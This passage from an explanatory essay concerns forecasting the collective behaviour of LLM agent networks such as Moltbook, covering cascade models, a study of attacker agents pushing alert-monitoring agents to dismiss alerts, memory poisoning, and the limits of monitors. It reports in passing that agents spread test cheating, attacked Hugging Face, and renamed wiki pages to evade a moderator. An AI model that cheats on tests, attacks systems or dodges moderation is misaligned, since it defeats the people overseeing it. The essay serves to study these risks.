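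But a much simpler method did better still. It estimates only the chance $a$ that an agent that agrees will still agree in the next round, and the chance $b$ that one that disagrees will switch. If a share $x_t$ agrees now, the forecast is

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,(1-x_t)$$

If 60% agree, $a$ is 95% and $b$ is 10%, the forecast for the next round is 61%. For Qwen, this method had less than a tenth of the squared error of a network-based surrogate adjusted to the same three rounds. The comparison somewhat favours the simple method, because Itkin estimated both of its numbers from scratch but adjusted only one term of the network-based surrogate. Even so, a forecaster should check that a complicated model of agents predicts better than a simple trend.

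### Forecasting an attack from harmless behaviour

Some of the most useful forecasts would be about conditions a group hasn't yet faced. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) tested whether a group's ordinary behaviour could predict its response to an attack. Twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B monitored a computer system and decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. They met in random pairs, and each remembered its last five meetings. The prompt rewarded them for matching their partner, so the pressure to conform was part of the instructions.

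Tests of agents on their own predicted group behaviour poorly in borderline cases. Alone, an agent dismissed one ambiguous alert about 39% of the time and a similar one about 34%. Groups without attackers dismissed the second more often, by 28 percentage points. Magistrali and Shani's forecast of the group's dismissal rate for that second alert, based on tests of a single agent, was 18 points too high.

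They instead used records from 12 harmless runs. For each number $d$ of dismissals among an agent's five remembered meetings, they calculated the average probability $g(d)$ that the agent would dismiss the alert. They planned to add attackers that always dismissed it. If $a$ of the $N$ agents are attackers and honest agents dismiss at rate $x$, the chance of meeting a dismissal is approximately

$$\phi = \frac{(N-a)x + a}{N}$$

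With 4 attackers among 12 agents and honest agents dismissing 65% of the time, $\phi$ is about 77%. The forecast is the value of $x$ that reproduces itself when agents respond to that pressure:

$$x = \sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\phi^d(1-\phi)^{5-d}\,g(d)$$

This method uses the same idea as the cascade forecast, but with responses from agents that had memories of real interactions. It assumes that attackers change how many dismissals an agent remembers, but not how the agent responds to a given number of them.

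Magistrali and Shani recorded three forecasts before running the attacks:

| Attackers | Forecast dismissal rate | Observed rate among honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 of 12 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 of 12 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The errors were all below 0.8 percentage points. The researchers had set a tolerance of five points, which was too generous to test much, since a constant guess of 65% would also have passed. Unlike a constant guess, the forecasts did follow the rise from two attackers to five. However, the test wasn't completely blind, because the researchers had used earlier attacks with similar numbers of attackers to help choose the type of model.

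The same response curve gave forecasts within the tolerance for groups of 24 and 48 agents. But in 8 of 12 conditions, the observed rate fell below the model's narrower range of likely values, so the model tended to predict too many dismissals. The method also predicted recovery fairly well. After the researchers replaced six attackers with honest agents, the average returned close to the forecast level, whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30.

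Forecasts were worse for runs in which honest agents could read one another's explanations. These agents dismissed the alert less often than forecast, and adding attackers made little difference. A curve based only on the number of dismissals can't account for how persuasive an explanation is.

The study also doesn't predict when a group will be captured. Magistrali and Shani counted a group as captured when at least three quarters of its honest agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. A group can briefly cross that line while its average stays below it, so an accurate forecast of the average doesn't show when capture will happen. It is also unclear whether the method works with other models. Qwen, Gemma and Phi agents gave nearly the same answer whatever their partners had done, so there was too little variation to test it.

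### Which predictions worked, and under what conditions

| Study | What was predictable | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Alisch and colleagues | Overall network measures across reruns, and to a small extent which pairs formed | Same 50 agents, model and platforms, with no task |
| El and colleagues | The next opinion, and the mix of group outcomes | One question with two answers, a known network, eight rounds, no memory |
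| *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* | Size and tipping point of cascades | One model, measured posts, known numbers of contacts, no memory |
| Magistrali and Shani | Average dismissal rate under attack | One model, one type of task, five remembered meetings, known number of attackers |

Forecasts worked best for averages and for the next step, and less well for particular relationships or the course of one discussion. A forecaster may know how often groups split, for example, but not whether a particular group will. This fits the results of the song and committee experiments. The most popular songs differed between worlds that started the same, and a few words could change a committee's decision.

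Alisch and colleagues' agents were the most like those on a social platform, because they chose their partners and wrote their own memories. But the researchers found the stable measures by running the whole world repeatedly, not by calculating them in advance from tests on its agents. Researchers who did make such calculations limited their agents to one choice between two options and controlled whom the agents could meet or hear from. None of the researchers in these studies predicted a topic, kind of relationship or invention that the agents had not yet produced.

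## Why is an open platform harder to forecast?

Forecasts of closed groups have worked best when predicting averages and the next step. People who run or study an open platform often want more specific predictions, such as whether a particular scam will spread next week. The platform also keeps changing, because nobody controls which agents join, which models they run on or what their owners tell them to do.

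### Three kinds of forecast

| Target | Example | A good forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical pattern | How unevenly will comments be spread over next month's posts? | Comes close to the observed figure |
| Range of outcomes | How likely is a post to get 100 comments? | Gives 20% to things that happen 20% of the time |
| Particular event | Which post will get the most comments, and when? | Picks the right post and time |

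A forecaster can predict overall patterns very well and still fail to predict individual events. On Moltbook, about one post in 200 gets 100 comments or more, and these few posts hold most of the comments. A forecaster who knows that this will also be true next month, but knows nothing about the individual posts, can only give each post about a 0.5% chance of reaching 100 comments. That would be right on average, but it wouldn't help anyone find those posts.

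Even patterns don't always carry over from one platform to another. Going by the results of De Marzo and colleagues, a forecast for Moltbook made in January and based on Reddit would have been right about how attention concentrates and fades. It would have been wrong about upvotes, which grow in proportion to discussion on Reddit but more slowly on Moltbook.

A forecast that gives a range of outcomes is hard to check on a live platform because the platform has only one history. A forecaster can test probabilities for events that happen often, such as a post reaching 100 comments, but can't test them in the same way for a one-off event such as Meta's purchase of Moltbook.

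### How predictable are cascades among people?

The gap between averages and single outcomes is well documented on human platforms. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many retweets a tweet with a link would get, using only information available before anyone had shared it. From a set of 852 million tweets from February 2015, they used the first three weeks to fit their models and the last week to test them.

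Their score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. If $S$ is the number of retweets and $Q$ is what the forecaster knows in advance, the best possible score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid Q)]}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}$$

Suppose half of all tweets average 10 retweets and the other half average 20, with a standard deviation of 10 within each half. The variance is then 100 within each half and 125 overall. A forecaster who knows only which half each tweet belongs to can therefore explain just 20% of the variance in retweets.

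Predictions based on information about the content had an $R^2$ below 0.05, even when that information included how well the same link had done before. Predictions based on basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, had an $R^2$ close to 0.2. Adding the author's past retweets raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 on a smaller set of tweets with complete data. Martin and colleagues also cite an earlier Twitter study with an $R^2$ of about 0.34 for individual tweets but 0.98 for averages.

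To estimate how much of the error was due to chance, they simulated cascades on a network of 7 million accounts, restarting each cascade 1,000 times from the same conditions. If all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew everything about the starting conditions could score at most about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% between posts, the best possible score fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew exactly how infectious each post was. More infectious posts produce larger cascades, whose sizes also vary more by chance.

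Small errors in what the forecaster knows also matter. If each share leads on average to $R$ more shares, and $R$ is below 1, the average cascade has

$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

shares in total. That is 10 shares when $R$ is 0.90 and 20 when it is 0.95, so an error of less than 6% in $R$ can double the forecast. The effect is largest for posts with an $R$ close to 1, which are also the ones most likely to spread widely.

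Martin and colleagues conclude, from indirect evidence, that the practical limit is probably close to what they achieved. They described content mainly by website, subject and topic, so a current language model might learn more from the text itself. But the simulation shows that some of the error would remain even with perfect information.

Forecasters can better predict how far a post will spread after seeing its first reshares. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 photos on Facebook that people had reshared at least five times. After seeing the first five reshares, they predicted whether a photo would reach ten. About half of the photos did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their full method was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% using only the timing of views and reshares and 55.8% using only the content.

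Cheng and colleagues found that the larger a cascade grew, the easier it was to predict whether it would double. It was still hard to tell from the first few reshares which of the largest cascades would grow largest. The researchers also compared copies of the same photo uploaded by different accounts. The copies' success varied greatly, but after seeing the start of ten of these cascades, they could pick the largest 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

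These results are compatible with those of Martin and colleagues, because a forecaster who has seen the first reshares already knows how some of the chance events turned out. The method doesn't work for a post that nobody has shared yet.

A researcher can put the same choice to a copy of an agent thousands of times, which should make agents easier to forecast than people in one respect. This is harder on an open platform, because an accurate copy would need the persona and memory files on the owner's machine.

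### What the closed-group forecasts relied on

The researchers who forecast closed groups knew the agents, had listed the possible choices, controlled who could see whom and kept the models fixed. None of these conditions lasts long on an open platform.

Any survey of the agents soon goes out of date because newcomers replace them. In the Moltbook communities that Li, Han and colleagues studied, agents stayed for about three and a half weeks on average. If they left at a constant rate, about 10% of today's members would still be there in eight weeks. A forecast that depends on particular agents would fail, but a forecast of a community's average style might still hold, because newcomers tend to write like the community they join.

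An owner can also switch an agent to a new model while keeping its name, persona and notes. In Vaid's experiments, nearly all GPT-5.6 Luna agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 agents never did. A forecast of cheating based on Luna would be badly wrong for a platform whose owners had switched to Opus.

Owners can also cause sudden changes that their agents' earlier behaviour would not suggest. For example, the flood of token posts on 9 February probably came from a new opportunity for owners to make money, so a model fitted to the previous week's posts would have had little chance of predicting it.

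New tools can connect agents in ways an observer can't see. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander noticed that eudaemon_0 had started writing constantly about *ikhlas*, an Islamic idea of sincerity. It wrote that it had learned more about it in a private conversation with AI-Noon, the prayer-reminder agent. Alexander guessed that the two had used a messaging app built by eudaemon_0's owner, and that the app kept other agents' messages permanently in context. If he is right, a map of who replied to whom on Moltbook would miss the connection, and a measure of how easily agents pick up ideas from a feed would be too low for eudaemon_0.

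The hardest condition to replace is a complete list of outcomes. Statisticians can estimate how often something new will appear. In the Good–Turing estimate, if $N_1$ of the kinds seen in $n$ observations have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about

$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose an observer sorts 1,000 posts by topic and 30 topics appear only once. The chance that the next post will have a new topic is then about 3%, but the observer can't tell what that topic would be. The estimate also assumes that the posts are independent draws from a fixed mix, which isn't true when agents copy each other or a new tool arrives.

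A list of the places where agents might coordinate can leave some out. In May, agents left messages on a dormant German wiki. Someone making such a list beforehand would probably have included Moltbook and similar sites, but not that wiki.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but a forecast about people or agents can change what they do. Let $p$ be the published probability of an event and $f(p)$ the actual probability once everyone has read the forecast. The forecast is accurate only if

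$$p = f(p)$$

Suppose agents are more likely to repost something if they expect it to become popular, so that publishing a forecast of $p$ makes the true chance of popularity $f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$. Publishing a forecast of 10% then makes the true chance 18%, and publishing 18% makes it about 24%. Only a forecast of 50% would be accurate.

In other cases, no accurate forecast exists. Suppose moderators stop a scam whenever its published chance of spreading is above 50%, and it always spreads otherwise. A forecast of 60% would make the true chance zero, and a forecast of 40% would make it 100%. If the true chance $f$ changes smoothly with the published forecast, at least one accurate forecast always exists, but finding it requires knowing how everyone will react.

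A forecast can give people a reason to change the outcome. The prediction market Polymarket let people bet on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February. A "Yes" share paid one dollar if this happened, so its price was a rough estimate of the probability, but anyone who held a share also had a reason to bring about a lawsuit. According to *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?*, the price reached nearly 45 cents within weeks of Moltbook's launch.

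The rules, which appear on the market-data site Struct, allowed a person to file the suit on an agent's behalf, and the suit would count even if a court later dismissed it. Someone who bought 2,000 "Yes" shares at 45 cents would have paid $900 and made a profit of $1,100 if a suit appeared. Filing a claim costs less than that profit in many US courts. The trading data don't show whether anyone both bet on a suit and filed one.

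Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026), published on 2 February, had already dismissed one apparent lawsuit as a stunt, because an agent is not a legal person. In the last trades that Struct lists, "Yes" sold for 99.9 cents, so traders were almost certain the bet would pay out. The 45% forecast was probably about what people would do with an agent's name, rather than what agents would do by themselves.

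Agents can also react to what people write about them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got the idea from a published paper about the test they were taking. Any public forecast of how agents will behave in a test could also end up in their context.

### Can prediction replace participation?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that these problems can't be solved by better forecasting alone. By "solipsistic" they mean a system whose designers train and test it as if the world did not respond to it. In the standard mathematics, the chance $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ is fixed. Once a system with a policy $\pi$ is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it, so that

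$$P_\pi(s' \mid s, a) \neq P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The more a system exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour, and the pattern disappears. Agents on the German wiki did something like this when they chose names for their backup pages to escape a moderator who was deleting pages in alphabetical order.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that any system, however capable, could predict how others will adapt. Deploying a new system creates situations with no precedent in past data. Others may react to the prediction itself. And there are too many possible combinations of behaviour to model.

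Trivedi and colleagues add that even perfect predictions would not be enough, because people disagree about values and, in an open society, need ways to challenge decisions that affect them. They therefore want AI systems to take part as people, institutions and other systems settle on arrangements and revise them.

The evidence from agent networks supports some of these points better than others. The number of possible combinations, for example, need not prevent a forecast of the total. If 1,000 agents each decide whether to share a post, there are about $10^{301}$ possible results, but the mean-field forecasts of cascades predicted how many agents would share without considering each result.

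Some broad patterns also carry over to new settings, as the concentration of attention on Moltbook shows. Trivedi and colleagues partly accept this when they describe the ways others adapt as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". But the unexpected pattern in upvotes shows that it is hard to predict which patterns will carry over.

A pattern is probably more likely to last if nobody gains by breaking it. Few people have a reason to make attention on Moltbook less concentrated. But if a platform started removing accounts that post at irregular times, owners who steer their agents would have reason to schedule the agents' posts. Relying on a prediction is therefore hardest to justify when an operator uses it to control others.

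The point about participation doesn't depend on how accurate the forecasts are. Even if Moltbook could predict exactly how a new ranking formula would affect every agent, owners might still disagree about whether the result was desirable, and the forecast couldn't settle that disagreement.

However, Trivedi and colleagues don't show that forecasting is of little use. They recommend testing systems among others that adapt to them and calibrating these tests against real use, which is a way to improve predictions. Their case rests on theory and examples, not on measurements of how quickly patterns break down on agent platforms. Prediction can help people choose rules, but they would still need to watch what happens and be able to change those rules.

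### What people expected in early 2026

In February 2026, a user of the LessWrong forum asked in *Predictions of moltbook, crustafarians, and SOUL.md* who had predicted Moltbook. Several people replied that its general character hadn't surprised them, but nobody produced a written forecast that closely matched events. The nearest suggestions were a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on economies of AI agents and a 2001 short story featuring uploaded lobsters. One person who wasn't greatly surprised by the site still hadn't expected more than half of the posts to be about self-improvement. Events can easily feel predictable afterwards, so written forecasts are much better evidence than a lack of surprise.

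Some statements from the first days were too vague to check. On 1 February, Schlicht posted that individual agents would one day become famous and suggested that some would have fans. He gave no date and no definition of fame, so his forecast can't be proved wrong. A few agents, such as eudaemon_0, were already well known on the site, but Li, Li and Zhou found no lasting leaders in its first weeks. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* raised the possibility that the site was the start of an agent economy. By the end of February, trade on Moltbook consisted largely of posts minting tokens, but that is weak evidence about agents trading elsewhere.

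On 2 February, Alexander reported that an agent called ClaudeAlliance had proposed a strike in which agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours, provisionally on 1 March. Two other agents had offered to join. He said that even a small strike would make him take Moltbook more seriously as something "real", but he doubted that agents suited to tasks of about four hours could organise one a month ahead.

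The number of posts per day roughly halved around 1 March. The cause was probably a new instruction from Moltbook, which had just told agents not to post merely because time had passed. The strikers had planned to change models, not to stop posting, but someone who judged the forecast by activity alone could have taken the drop as evidence that the strike had succeeded.

Alexander's reason for doubt looks weaker since July, when OpenAI's agents kept a shared project going for days by leaving each other messages. In February, Artificial Lawyer asked what agents could do of any significance without major organisations' cooperation. The July attack on Hugging Face is one answer, although the agents involved had nothing to do with Moltbook.

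A warning about how agents could be attacked held up better. In January, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that harmful instructions could enter an agent's memory as harmless-looking fragments and combine later (Fortune, 2026). Zhang and colleagues later showed that false claims from a social feed could enter memory and affect answers in later sessions. They didn't test whether fragments combine into an attack, so their result confirms only part of the warning.

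These statements are too few and too selective to show how good forecasters are in general. They do suggest that identifying what could go wrong was easier than predicting where or when it would happen. The year's most serious known incidents involved agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately, not agents on a social network.

### What operators can do without a precise forecast

An operator can reduce harm without knowing exactly what will happen, although some precautions have much more evidence behind them than others.

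Testing a whole population before release has the best experimental support. In the security-alert experiment, records of harmless group runs predicted the average response to attack well, but tests of a single agent predicted group behaviour poorly. The test has to resemble real use, though, because behaviour can differ between tasks. Every agent followed the rules on one of Vaid's two programming problems, while cheating spread on the other.

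The number of runs matters too. If a population behaves well in all of $n$ independent runs, the true rate of failure could still plausibly be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After thirty test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That limit applies only if the live population is like the one in the test.

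Good evidence also supports watching for early signs, at least for popularity. Cheng and colleagues used early reshares to help predict which photos would spread, and the first 30 agents' choices often predicted which songs would stay popular. Emergence AI's claim that its worlds could be told apart in the first week is weaker evidence, because the worlds ran on different models.

Harm is harder to spot than popularity because it is rarer. Suppose one thread in 1,000 leads to serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of such threads but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 threads, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged threads would be harmful. The monitor could help decide which threads a person or a slower check should examine next, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

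Someone also has to act on a warning in time. In Google DeepMind's swarm, nobody read the agents' complaints during the 27 minutes when false proofs took over. An operator might need a way to pause a thread or a shared library automatically while someone investigates.

Limiting how often agents post could give more time to respond as cheating spreads. If each round of copying multiplied the number of cheaters by 1.8, ten rounds would multiply it by about 360. Ten rounds would take five hours if agents acted every 30 minutes, but 40 hours if they acted every four hours. The limit would not stop the spread unless it also reduced the number of agents that see or copy each cheat.

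There is little evidence for such limits. The drop in Moltbook's posts around 1 March followed an instruction, not an enforced limit. A per-account limit would have stopped one agent from writing nearly all the comments on ClawPrint. It would do less on a site like Moltbook, where one owner could register many accounts.

Staged access means letting in a few agents first, or giving a new tool to only some of them, before including everyone. This limits the damage from problems that appear early. If the operator chooses the first group at random, it can also compare that group with the rest. But some problems may appear only at full size. In the cascade experiment, the same fraction of sharers had much more effect on agents with many contacts, so a small trial could look safe even if a larger network would not be. None of the experiments on agent networks described here tested staged access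 directly.

Logs have proved useful for finding out what happened. METR could tell copying from independent invention on OpenAI's message board because it could read the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI had accidentally erased the messages on an earlier board. On a social platform, the most useful record would be a list of the posts each agent fetched. The studies of Moltbook lacked this record. Logs don't prevent misconduct by themselves, and a record of private messages creates risks for owners if it leaks, as Moltbook's database did in its first week.
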